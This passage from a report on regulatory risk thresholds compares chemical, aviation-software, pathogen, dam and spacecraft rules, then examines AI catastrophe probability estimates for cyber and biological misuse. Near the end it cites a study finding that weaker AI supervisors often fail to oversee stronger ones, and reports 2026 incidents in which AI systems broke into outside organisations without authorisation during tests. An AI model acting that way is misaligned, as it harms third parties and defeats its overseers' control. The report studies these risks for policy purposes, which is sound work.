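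EPA gave some weight to likelihood. It treated volatility as a sign of how likely a chemical was to escape into the air, and it also looked at each chemical's accident record. It first proposed to include liquids that barely evaporate, then dropped 18 of them because workers could probably contain a spill before much of it reached the neighbours.

Some companies and other commenters wanted the thresholds to reflect conditions at each site, such as its safety devices and the number of people nearby. EPA refused because chlorine and ammonia have too many uses for the agency to assess every one, and because a chemical remains dangerous when someone handles it in an unusual way. EPA thought site conditions belonged in the accident plans that the thresholds trigger.

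The European Union's Seveso III Directive of 2012 works similarly but has two tiers. A site with at least 10 tonnes of chlorine must notify the authorities and adopt an accident prevention policy, and a site with at least 25 tonnes must also write a full safety report. The American threshold for chlorine is about 1.1 tonnes, roughly a ninth of the lower European one. For methyl isocyanate, the chemical released at Bhopal, the American threshold is 4.5 tonnes, 30 times the European one of 0.15 tonnes. Both sets of regulators started from the same kinds of evidence, so neither can have a strong justification for its exact figures.

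Differences of this size matter less than they would for a ban, because a site that exceeds the threshold only has to do more planning. EPA also says quantities below its thresholds are not necessarily safe. American companies have a general duty to prevent accidents with extremely hazardous chemicals, whatever quantity they hold.

The thresholds are still in use, but European regulators consider probabilities at the next stage, the safety report, which must describe possible major accidents along with their probability or the conditions in which they could happen. Dutch planners go further and generally keep homes out of areas where a person who was always there would have a yearly chance above 1 in a million of being killed by an accident at a plant. A rule based only on the worst possible release could leave large areas of valuable land empty.

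### Emergency exposure levels

Acute exposure guideline levels (AEGLs) are American exposure thresholds for people caught in a chemical release. Each chemical has three levels, for exposures that last from ten minutes to eight hours. For an hour of breathing chlorine, they are:

- 0.5 parts per million, above which people may feel notable discomfort;
- 2 parts per million, above which they may suffer lasting injury or be unable to escape;
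- 20 parts per million, above which they may die.

An emergency planner can combine Acute Exposure Guideline Levels (AEGLs) with a forecast of where a gas cloud will drift to decide which streets to evacuate. The planner doesn't need the probability of a leak to use AEGLs this way, because the leak has already happened or the plan assumes that it has.

For the same reason, a regulator cannot use AEGLs alone to decide whether a plant is acceptable. AEGLs give a rough version of f(E) in ICRP's rule for potential exposures, but the regulator would also need the probability of a leak and a limit on the risk.

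### Aircraft software

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is hard to apply to software because software doesn't wear out. A mistake in the code is there from the start and causes a failure only when the software receives certain inputs. Manufacturers therefore give each piece of software an assurance level based on the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft. The table shows the levels in DO-178C, the standard that American and European regulators accept.

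| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Objectives the developer must meet | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition that can change a decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, with each possible outcome |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement in the code |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set share of the code |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

Suppose a program sounds an alarm if the aircraft is low and descending fast. At level C, the tests must run every line of this code at least once. At level B, they must also include a case where the alarm sounds and one where it stays silent. At level A, they must also show that altitude and descent rate can each change the result on their own. Developers must trace each test to a written requirement, and at the higher levels someone other than the programmer must check much of the work.

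Nobody has shown that level A software fails less than once in a billion hours. The limit for a catastrophic failure is 100 times as strict as the one for a hazardous failure, but level A adds only two objectives to level B and requires more independent checking. The levels reflect a judgement about how much care each kind of software needs.

A short calculation shows why regulators settled for this. If software fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in a billion, testers need a run so long that software at that rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing it:

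T = −ln(0.05) / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 billion hours.

The test would take about 342,000 years, and longer if the software failed once. If a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flew 90 million hours over 30 years without a software failure, that would show only that the failure rate was below about one in 30 million hours.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli looked for ways around this problem. They first considered extrapolating from the fall in a program's failure rate as developers find and fix its faults. One experimental program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first repair and on fewer than 1 in 1,000 after its sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

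Another idea is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and let the versions vote. This would work well if the versions failed independently, but programmers may make the same mistakes, particularly in the difficult parts of a problem. To confirm that shared failures are rare enough, testers would need about as many hours of testing as they were trying to save.

Other software specialists reached similar conclusions. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* found that the reliability anyone can justify scientifically is "relatively modest", and Ladkin (2005) advised engineers to stop claiming very low failure rates that they cannot demonstrate.

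Less demanding reliability claims are easier to test. Software that shuts down a reactor might have to act only once a year. If it passes 3,000 realistic tests without a failure, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that developers should measure reliability where they can, because a developer who only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce the risk. He accepts that this won't be practical in every case, so standards are unlikely to require it.

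Assurance levels have been in use for more than 40 years, but they protect passengers only if the manufacturer judges severity correctly. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software called MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. Boeing had classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as major, two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would respond correctly within seconds. Crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The software met its specification, so more testing against that specification would not have found the problem.

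### Laboratories and pathogen research

Laboratories that handle microbes follow four biosafety levels, defined in an American manual that dates from 1984. The recommended level depends on how easily a microbe infects people, how severe the disease is, how it spreads and whether a treatment or vaccine exists. Work with harmless bacteria requires only level 1, while work with tuberculosis usually requires level 3 and Ebola level 4.

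When the manual was written, there were reports of infections among laboratory staff, but nobody knew how many people had done similar work without falling ill, so nobody could calculate an infection rate. The missing rate mattered little for everyday precautions such as gloves and ventilated cabinets, because their expense was small compared with the harm of a serious infection.

Probabilities became more important after 2011, when two research groups announced that they had made a bird flu virus more transmissible between mammals. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used past laboratory infections to estimate that each year of this kind of work in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of accidentally starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the experiments, replied that they had not accounted for his laboratory's extra precautions.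 He calculated that it would take more than 33 billion years for such an event to occur.

The two sides' probability estimates differ by a factor of more than a million. If a pandemic killed two million people, even the lower of Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimates would mean 200 expected deaths for each year of work in one laboratory. Fouchier's estimate would mean fewer than 0.0001. The choice between these two probabilities matters more to the decision than any plausible estimate of the research's benefits.

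The US government stopped new funding for some of these experiments in October 2014 and commissioned a study of their risks and benefits. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, completed the study in 2016 and concluded that data on human error in laboratories were too poor to predict how often accidents would infect staff. The study mostly compared the risk from altered viruses with the risk from natural ones, and described the benefits without putting them on the same scale as the risks. Its results could help officials find the experiments that most needed oversight, but could not show whether the total risk was acceptable.

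Officials then set a threshold based on the properties of the virus. A 2017 policy required a special review before the government would fund research likely to create a highly transmissible and highly virulent pathogen. Reviewers had to find that the benefits justified the risks and that no safer method could answer the same question. They could do this without stating a probability, although they still had to judge the risk.

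President Trump's executive order of May 2025 was stricter. It told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until a new policy was ready. Officials had 120 days to write one. The order covers work that could have serious consequences for society and that has any of seven outcomes, such as making a microbe more harmful or more transmissible. It sets no probability below which the work may continue.

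A suspension is harder to justify than a requirement for better ventilation, because the country loses the knowledge the research would have produced. Supporters of a suspension need to show either that the probability is above the break-even point or that the lost benefits are small. The 2016 study did not settle either question.

The World Health Organization has moved towards using likelihood to set precautions for ordinary laboratory work. Under its 2020 biosafety manual, staff judge how likely each procedure is to cause an infection and how bad the infection would be, then choose precautions to match. They describe the likelihood with words such as "unlikely" and "possible", so they don't need an accident rate.

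### The probable maximum flood

If a dam's failure could kill people, American engineers design the dam to survive the probable maximum flood, the largest flood they think could reach it. Despite its name, this flood has no stated probability. Engineers derive it mainly from the probable maximum precipitation, which the government has defined as the greatest depth of rain physically possible over a given area and time.

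To estimate this depth, engineers identify large storms in the historical record that could have struck the dam's catchment. They then scale up the rain to allow for wetter air. For example, with invented numbers, if a storm dropped 500 millimetres of rain when the air held 50 millimetres of water, and the air over the catchment can hold 70, the scaled storm would drop 500 × 70/50 = 700 millimetres.

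The National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024) found no compelling evidence that rainfall has an upper limit, and reported that storms have exceeded some of the estimated maximums. The estimates also depend heavily on judgement. During a storm at Smethport, Pennsylvania, in July 1942, someone used a mason jar to measure 780 millimetres of rain in four and a half hours. The estimates for much of the eastern United States depend on how far from Smethport engineers think this storm could have occurred.

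Engineers kept the method for more than 75 years, in part because floods larger than the design flood have rarely destroyed dams. They also had few alternatives, because rainfall records cover between 10 and a few hundred years, and the storms that matter for dam safety may come once in 10,000 years or less often.

Setting a design flood addresses only one cause of dam failure. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, notes that the United States introduced safety procedures for federal dams in 1978, after several major failures in that decade. The best known was the collapse of the Teton Dam in Idaho in 1976. Water eroded the dam from within as its reservoir filled for the first time, so designing it for a larger flood would not have prevented the collapse.

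The National Academies committee recommended redefining the probable maximum precipitation as a depth of rain with an extremely low yearly chance of being exceeded in a given climate. It roughly estimated that the yearly chance of exceeding present estimates ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million. Two dams built to the same standard could therefore differ a thousandfold in their risk from extreme rain.

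The United States has more than 16,000 high-hazard dams. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given year, which may seem small to the owner of one dam, about two would fail every year. The committee thought the public would probably not accept that. At 1 in 10 million, the country would expect about one failure every 600 years. The committee asked federal and state agencies to choose the figure because it depends on how much risk society will accept.

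The committee expects climate models to produce usable probabilities within about a decade, by simulating far more storms than anyone has recorded. Brief, intense storms over small areas will be the hardest to model, and half of the high-hazard dams have catchments smaller than 20 square kilometres. The Dutch switched from the highest recorded flood to flood probabilities after the disaster of 1953, but they had decades of tide records to estimate them from. American dam engineers are making the same switch partly because a changing climate has made the old records a poorer guide.

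### Microbes on spacecraft

If a spacecraft carries microbes to another world, scientists might later mistake them for native organisms, which could ruin the search for life there. In 1964 COSPAR, the international Committee on Space Research, recommended that a mission landing on a planet have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of contaminating it. According to the National Research Council's *Assessment of Planetary Protection Requirements for Spacecraft Missions* (2012), the historical record does not explain why COSPAR chose this number.

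To check a mission against the limit, scientists multiplied the number of microbes on board by the fraction expected to survive each stage, such as cleaning, the journey and radiation near the target. They also multiplied by the chance of landing somewhere habitable. An example calculation from 2000 for Europa, an icy moon of Jupiter with an ocean under its surface, gave a probability of 3.8 in 100,000, which was below the limit.

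The National Research Council concluded in 2012 that such results were unreliable. Scientists did not know most of the factors to within an order of magnitude, and many were related. Suppose 1 microbe in 1,000 survives the journey and 1 in 1,000 survives the radiation near Europa. If the two were independent, 1 in a million would survive both. But the microbes that survive the journey may be the ones that resist radiation, in which case almost 1 in 1,000 could survive both. Microbes on the same spacecraft also land in the same place, so either most of the survivors can reach the ocean or none can.

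The Council recommended replacing the calculation with seven yes-or-no questions. These include whether the icy body lacks liquid water, whether it lacks an element that life needs, and whether five hours of heating at 60°C would kill every microbe that could grow there. One "yes" would exempt the mission from the strictest precautions. If every answer were "no", the mission would have to heat the whole spacecraft to more than 110°C for 30 hours, or might have to be cancelled.

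The questions avoid multiplying poor estimates, but they still depend on probability. One is whether the spacecraft has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching a habitable environment within 1,000 years. The others concern what "current data indicate", which leaves experts to decide how sure they must be. If experts were wrong about liquid water one time in 50, a "yes" to that question alone could not justify 1-in-10,000 confidence.

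COSPAR did not follow the advice to stop multiplying probabilities. Its policy (COSPAR, 2026) applies strict controls to missions to icy worlds by default. A mission can avoid these controls by showing that the chance of any part of it reaching a place warmer than −28°C within 1,000 years is below 1 in 10,000. No known organism from Earth can reproduce below that temperature.

Some missions can show this without estimating how many microbes survive. For JUICE, a European mission to Jupiter's moon Ganymede, scientists calculated that material from a crash would take at least 7,000 years to reach warm enough ice. COSPAR doubts that a mission to Europa could make such a case, because Europa may have water close to the surface. A mission there must instead show that the chance of introducing a living microbe is below 1 in 10,000. The calculation includes the number of microbes at launch and their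 survival at each stage, and it uses cautious values for poorly known quantities. *Europa Clipper Planetary Protection Probabilistic Risk Assessment Summary* (Cowing, 2024) reports that NASA used this kind of calculation for its Europa Clipper spacecraft.

Mars missions have a simpler limit. An ordinary lander may carry at most 500,000 bacterial spores, with an average of no more than 300 per square metre. Technicians can check this by taking samples and counting what grows, without calculating a probability for each mission. COSPAR explains that the figures come from a probability target of 1 in 10,000. Like radiation dose limits, they turn a judgement about risk into something people can measure. The count is incomplete because scientists have managed to grow less than 1 per cent of the kinds of microbes found in nature.

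### When industries can do without probabilities

Regulators can most easily leave out probability when exceeding a threshold has mild consequences. Chemical companies can accept a threshold that is nine times stricter in one place than another because it only requires them to plan. They would object much more if the same threshold closed their plants. Dutch planners turned to probabilities to decide where people could build homes, and COSPAR uses them to decide which missions may skip expensive precautions. An AI threshold that triggers extra testing is closer to EPA's chemical thresholds, while one that forbids a release is closer to the suspension of pathogen research.

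Setting limits without accident probabilities also requires something else to measure. EPA had animal tests and records of past accidents to connect a chemical's properties with harm. Aircraft software had no such measure of danger, but its developers could check their work against written requirements, and regulators could watch how the software performed over many years of flying. AI developers can measure capabilities but have little evidence of how these relate to catastrophic harm. They also don't write a requirement for each thing a model may do, so they cannot check a model as thoroughly as aircraft developers can check an autopilot.

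Accidents often prompt the first rules, and regulators who need a rule quickly tend to base it on facts they already have. They may add probabilities later if data or methods improve, as the National Academies committee hopes will happen for dams. Probabilities are also harder for regulators to avoid when a country has many similar sites, since a risk that each owner can ignore may produce regular disasters across the country.

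Regulators have less reason to use accident probabilities when the estimates are poor, but the five cases show that poor estimates alone don't determine whether they use them. The Council wanted to drop the contamination calculation because its factors were so uncertain, while COSPAR kept it and required missions to use cautious values. COSPAR could do this because the strict rule applies unless a mission can justify an exception, so a mission that lacks good estimates must take more precautions. In the dispute over pathogen research, neither side had to accept the other's assumptions, and the government restricted the work without deciding whose probability estimate was right.

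## Whether the probability of a catastrophic AI incident can be estimated

Several research groups have estimated how likely an AI-assisted catastrophe is, or how much harm to expect from AI misuse. The most detailed estimates concern cybercrime and engineered epidemics. They combine a little measurement with a lot of expert judgement, so their accuracy depends heavily on that judgement, which is often hard to check.

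### From test scores to probabilities

Analysts begin with a scenario, such as gangs using an AI model to break into small companies and demand ransoms. They split it into parts: how many gangs try, how often they try, how likely each stage of the attack is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. They first estimate each part without AI, then ask experts how the value would change if the gangs had a model that could solve a particular test problem. Repeating the question with harder problems gives a rough curve linking test performance to the chance of success. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes expert judgement as an intermediate step, because nobody can yet calculate risk directly from a model's capabilities.

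The experts give a range for each value as well as a best guess, and a computer combines the ranges by drawing values from them at random. One draw might be 40 gangs, five attempts each, a 2 per cent success rate and $3 million of damage per success:

40 × 5 × 0.02 × $3 million = $12 million a year.

In a Monte Carlo simulation, analysts draw thousands of times from experts' estimates to get a spread of possible totals. The spread reflects the experts' uncertainty, but the simulation cannot correct a mistake that all the experts share.

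### A pilot on one step of an attack

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried the method on a single step of a cyberattack. A crime group has already tricked an employee of a large company by email and now has to make and install working malware. Professional forecasters had earlier put the group's chance of success at this step without AI at 25 per cent. The experts looked at five problems from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The fastest human team had solved the easiest in 7 minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours.

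Eleven of the 20 invited experts accepted, and seven answered every question. The researchers dropped the answers of two people who had misunderstood what was being asked. The remaining experts put the chance of success at 30 to 35 per cent with the models of the time, and at 40 to 65 per cent with a model that could solve even the hardest exercises.

The range is wide mainly because the experts discussed the problems in two groups, which reached different conclusions. For the second-hardest problem, the final answers in one group were 55, 60 and 60 per cent, while both answers in the other were 33 per cent. The group with the higher answers thought that a model this capable would help many gangs a lot, because their skills are limited. The other group thought that the exercises were neat, isolated puzzles, whereas writing real malware means solving many connected problems at once.

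If the other steps stayed the same, raising the probability of success at this step from 25 to 33 per cent would increase the number of successful attacks by about a third, and raising it to 58 per cent would more than double the number. Testing more models on Cybench would not show which group was right, because the groups disagreed about what Cybench measures. Murray and colleagues recommend experiments that compare what people can do with and without AI.

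### Nine models of cybercrime

The same research organisation, SaferAI, then built models of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom took part. These experts assessed only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Even that required up to 50 estimates from each expert (ten values at each of five levels of AI ability), with a range and a reason for each estimate, and a second round after a group discussion.

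For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts. To check this method, they also ran it on the ransomware scenario and compared the results with the human estimates. The model's probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. When the simulation combined all the values, the increase in total harm based on the human estimates could be more than ten times the increase based on the model's estimates. Small differences compound in this way because the values are multiplied together, so raising each of ten values by 30 per cent makes the total almost 14 times as large.

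The human experts also disagreed with each other, mostly about quantities, and they disagreed more on harder test problems. An expert whose answers are far from everyone else's has a reason to be less sure of them and give a wider range. Some experts consistently gave wider ranges when their answers were far from the rest, but others hardly ever did. One expert's value for AI-assisted attacks was a third of the value without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the starting figure.

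In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI models of late 2025 increased expected harm, with the largest increase for phishing by amateurs. In the other two, espionage by top-level attackers and ransomware against large companies, AI seemed to reduce it. The simulated experts argued that unreliable AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but part of the reduction came from how the experts stated their uncertainty. In an invented example, an attack usually costs $1 million but one in ten costs $100 million, so the average is $10.9 million. An estimator who replaces those figures with "between $1 million and $2 million" lowers the average by more than four-fifths without having learned anything about AI.

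Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They left out new defences and assumed that attackers can get around a model's safeguards. Their estimates, like the one for Claude Mythos Preview, are average losses per year, so they do not give the probability of a single catastrophe. The researchers say that experts find it hard to estimate rare, extreme losses intuitively, and that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability of harm above a certain amount.

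### Estimates for human-caused epidemics

Biology has fewer data, but researchers have estimated the probability of a catastrophe directly. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. It asked for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 per cent, and 1.5 per cent if an AI model matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

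The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, also asked experts about a scenario in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median expert put the risk at 1.25 per cent in that scenario, and at 0.4 per cent if AI companies also protected their models against users who try to trick them and the law required companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Because the 1.5 per cent estimate comes from a different scenario, comparing it with the 0.4 per cent estimate does not show how much these safeguards would reduce the risk.

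By April 2025 an OpenAI model, o3, had matched the virologists on the test, which most participants had not expected before 2030. Experts may still not put the risk at 1.5 per cent, because an expert who learns that a model passed the test years early may decide that the test is a weaker sign of danger than it seemed.

A later survey suggests that something like this happened. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, questioned 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their median estimate of the probability for 2028 was again 0.3 per cent, this time for an outbreak that caused 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The respondents and the question differed, so the surveys are not strictly comparable, but there was no sign of a fivefold increase. The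 middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range.

The same forecasters had predicted the result of the laboratory trial with novices described earlier. Their median prediction was that 27 per cent of the AI group would finish the core tasks, but 5.2 per cent did. The virologists' median was 40 per cent and the superforecasters' was 16 per cent, although with such small groups the difference could be due to chance. After learning the result, 65 of the 77 forecasters estimated the risk of an outbreak again, and the median estimate fell only from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. One of the best experiments available therefore barely changed the estimate, which is reasonable because novices' laboratory skills are one factor among many.

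*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses a risk model instead of asking for the total probability directly. The model covers attacks by one to five people that cause an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. Righetti estimated how the yearly probability of such an attack would change if AI enabled a further 10 per cent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped attackers with planning. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the analysis and gave their own figures. Their medians were close to Righetti's, but this is only mildly reassuring because they had seen his analysis.

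| Source | Event in one year | Starting estimate | Estimate with more capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Parry and colleagues | Human-caused outbreak, at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3%, then 0.2% after the trial | 0.7% if a future trial finds that AI makes novices five times as successful |
| Righetti | Epidemic caused by one to five attackers, over 10,000 deaths | 0.15% (range 0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (range 0.15–13%) |
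| Righetti's reviewers | As above | 0.1% (range 0.01–1%) | 0.6% (range 0.1–3.3%) |

A decade without such an epidemic would do little to show which of these figures is right, because it is likely under both. Its probability would be 97 per cent if the true risk were 0.3 per cent a year, and 86 per cent if the risk were 1.5 per cent.

### The case against using such numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They argue that these estimates rest on personal judgement because the other two methods they consider are unavailable. There is no set of similar cases to count, as an insurer counts past accidents among similar drivers. There is also no theory comparable to the physics that astronomers use, along with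 the record of smaller impacts, to estimate how often a large asteroid will hit the Earth.

Personal judgement can be accurate, as it often is in weather forecasting, but forecasters of rare events get little feedback. If one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1 per cent chance and another gives each a 0.1 per cent chance, the probability that none happens is 37 per cent on the first forecast and 90 per cent on the second. Even 100 events may therefore not show which forecaster is more accurate. Debate does not reliably produce agreement either. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent and superforecasters put it at 0.38 per cent, and months of argument hardly narrowed the gap.

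Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, and that a guessed probability is such a belief. They want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk turns out to be negligible.

Their argument is weaker for the smaller catastrophes covered by state law, because some of these have happened before. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 caused about $10 billion in damage, according to a White House estimate, without help from modern AI. An analyst can start from the frequency of such attacks and estimate how much AI changes it. There is no comparable record of mass-casualty attacks with engineered viruses.

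Deliberate attackers make even a good record less useful for estimating probability. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, give the example of a system that detects phishing emails. If each email had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker who sent 100 would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. But attackers learn from the emails that fail, so the true chance is higher.

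Estimates also leave out scenarios that nobody has listed. Murray and colleagues concede that a completely new type of attack would require a different approach, because their method estimates how much AI multiplies existing activity and so gives zero for attacks that have never occurred. Righetti's figures also exclude states and larger terrorist groups, so he describes them as closer to a lower bound on the biological risk from AI.

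Even for a listed scenario, the result can depend on how an analyst divides it into steps. The political scientist John Mueller named 20 obstacles that a terrorist group would have to overcome to carry out a nuclear attack. The group's overall chance of success is about one in a million if it has an even chance at each obstacle, and about one in 3.5 billion if it has a one-in-three chance at each. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist, used a model with fewer steps and put the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years at 29 per cent. Mueller's figures are for a single group's attempt, but that explains only a small part of the gap.

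### The case for stating the numbers anyway

A government that declines to estimate a risk still has to decide what to do about it. If it allows a model's release because nobody has reliable evidence of danger, it is treating the risk as low. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves argue that restrictive policies are likely to increase existential risk, which is also a judgement about probability. If nobody can estimate the risk well enough to justify a restriction, it is hard to see how anyone can tell that the restriction would probably increase it.

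Their test for good policy also excludes any precaution whose only benefit is to prevent a catastrophe, however little it costs, because it would be wasted if the risk were negligible. Better computer security passes because it is useful with or without AI catastrophes.

Touzet and colleagues argue that scenarios and estimates should be used together. A government given a list of ten possible disasters without likelihoods has no reason to spend money on one before another. If it is told only that the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, it can't tell which safeguard would reduce the risk or what evidence would change the figure. With both, people can find the step they disagree about, as the two groups in the malware pilot did. Touzet and colleagues also warn that people tend to trust precise-looking numbers too much.

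The biology estimates are good enough for some decisions and not for others. At $10 million a life, an epidemic that killed 100,000 people would cost $1 trillion. Suppose that a precaution would halve the chance of such an epidemic. Its break-even probability depends on what it costs:

| Yearly cost | Break-even probability | Compared with the forecasts in the later survey |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.002% | Below the middle half of forecasts |
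| $1 billion | 0.2% | Near the median |
| $10 billion | 2% | Above the middle half of forecasts |

More than three-quarters of the forecasters should support the $10 million precaution, and fewer than a quarter should support the $10 billion one if they count only epidemics of at least this size. For the $1 billion precaution, a regulator would have to decide which forecasters to believe. The sceptics' criticism matters most in cases like this, where a small change in an unreliable number would change the decision.

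### Why very small probabilities are hard to claim

A developer might try to avoid the whole dispute by showing that its model's risk is extremely small. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explain why this is difficult in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Any calculation of a tiny risk depends on an argument, and the argument may be wrong. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

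P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Readers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious mistake, and that the risk would be 1 in 10,000 if it did. The chance that the report is mistaken and the catastrophe happens is then 1 in 10 million, 100 times the risk in the report. The only ways to lower that figure are to make a mistake less likely or to find separate evidence that the catastrophe is unlikely, so more careful arithmetic within the report would not help.

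Serious mistakes occur in well-funded science. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of about 6 million tonnes of TNT. It released the energy of 15 million, because one form of lithium in the bomb took part in the reaction when they had assumed it would not. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

Physicists have faced a similar problem with particle colliders. Before Brookhaven National Laboratory started a new collider in 2000, some people worried that it might create an exotic form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into the same matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or stars. One group used this record to calculate an upper bound of 2 in 100 million on the chance of disaster. The physicist Adrian Kent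 pointed out that, with 6 billion people alive, this bound still allowed up to 120 expected deaths. Another review's most cautious bound allowed up to 60,000. Kent argued that these bounds alone were not reassuring enough, though he did not claim that the actual risk was close to them.

The safety case for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, which started in 2008, used several lines of argument. Some people feared that the collider would create microscopic black holes. Theory predicts that these would evaporate at once. In case the theory was wrong, physicists turned to cosmic rays again. But a black hole created by a cosmic ray would move so fast that it might pass straight through the Earth, while one created in a collider might be slow enough to stay. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop fast black holes and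 have survived for a very long time.

Combining separate arguments protects against a mistake in one of them only if they fail independently, as the sensors on the irradiation room's door do. An AI developer could try to combine arguments in the same way, for example by showing that a model fails dangerous tasks and that its safeguards would stop an attacker. But one mistake could undermine both arguments, such as underestimating what skilled users can get a model to do. AI also has no equivalent of the cosmic ray collisions that had already repeated the experiment many times in nature.

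Suppose a developer claims a yearly risk of 1 in a million for a new model. An outside reviewer thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that the tests missed something important, in which case the risk would be 1 in 1,000. Under Ord and his colleagues' formula, the reviewer should estimate the overall risk at about 1 in 20,000, or 50 times the developer's figure. Given the current standard of AI testing, a regulator should not believe claims that the risk is as low as 1 in a million.

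### Compton's limit and its AI descendant

The first atomic test, in July 1945, raised the question of whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported a conversation with Arthur Compton, a leader of the American bomb project. Compton had reportedly decided to stop if the chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people then alive, a risk of three in a million amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths.

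Probably no one calculated such a probability. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical physicists, later said that ignition was impossible. In a technical report completed in 1946, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller found that burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it, so the reaction would die out, but they did not give a probability of ignition. They still recommended more work because their argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. Compton's limit is therefore a better example of choosing a risk threshold in advance than of measuring a risk against one.

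The physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate what he calls the Compton constant, the probability that humans lose control of an extremely powerful AI. His own estimate is above 90 per cent. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), he and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used four games, including a debate and a search for hidden flaws in computer code, to study whether weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. When the stronger system was 400 points ahead on the kind of scale used to rank chess players, supervision succeeded about 52 per cent of the time in the debate game and less than 14 per cent of the time in the other three.

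These results are a reason not to rely on this form of supervision, but they come from a game. To use them to estimate the probability of losing control over the world, an analyst has to make assumptions about how capable future systems will be, whether they will try to escape and what other safeguards will exist. Ord and his colleagues' formula also applies to high estimates. If an argument implies a 90 per cent risk but has an even chance of being wrong, and the risk is 2 per cent if the argument is wrong, the overall estimate is 46 per cent.

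### What the break-ins of 2026 can reveal

By the end of September 2026, developers had disclosed at least five incidents in which AI systems hacked into real targets without authorisation. One was the Hugging Face break-in in July. Anadolu Agency reported that month that Anthropic's models had breached three outside organisations during tests that people had set up wrongly, and Reuters reported in September that the company had disclosed a fourth incident. None of these incidents met California's definition of a catastrophe.

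These incidents are strong evidence about the chance of an unauthorised break-in, which is one step in a risk model. An estimate of 1 in 1,000 per year was almost certainly too low. However, the incidents are weak evidence about how often such a break-in would become a catastrophe. By the same calculation as for failure-free software tests, five independent incidents without a catastrophe still allow a chance of up to 45 per cent that any one break-in would become catastrophic. It would take about 300 such incidents to lower that limit to 1 per cent.

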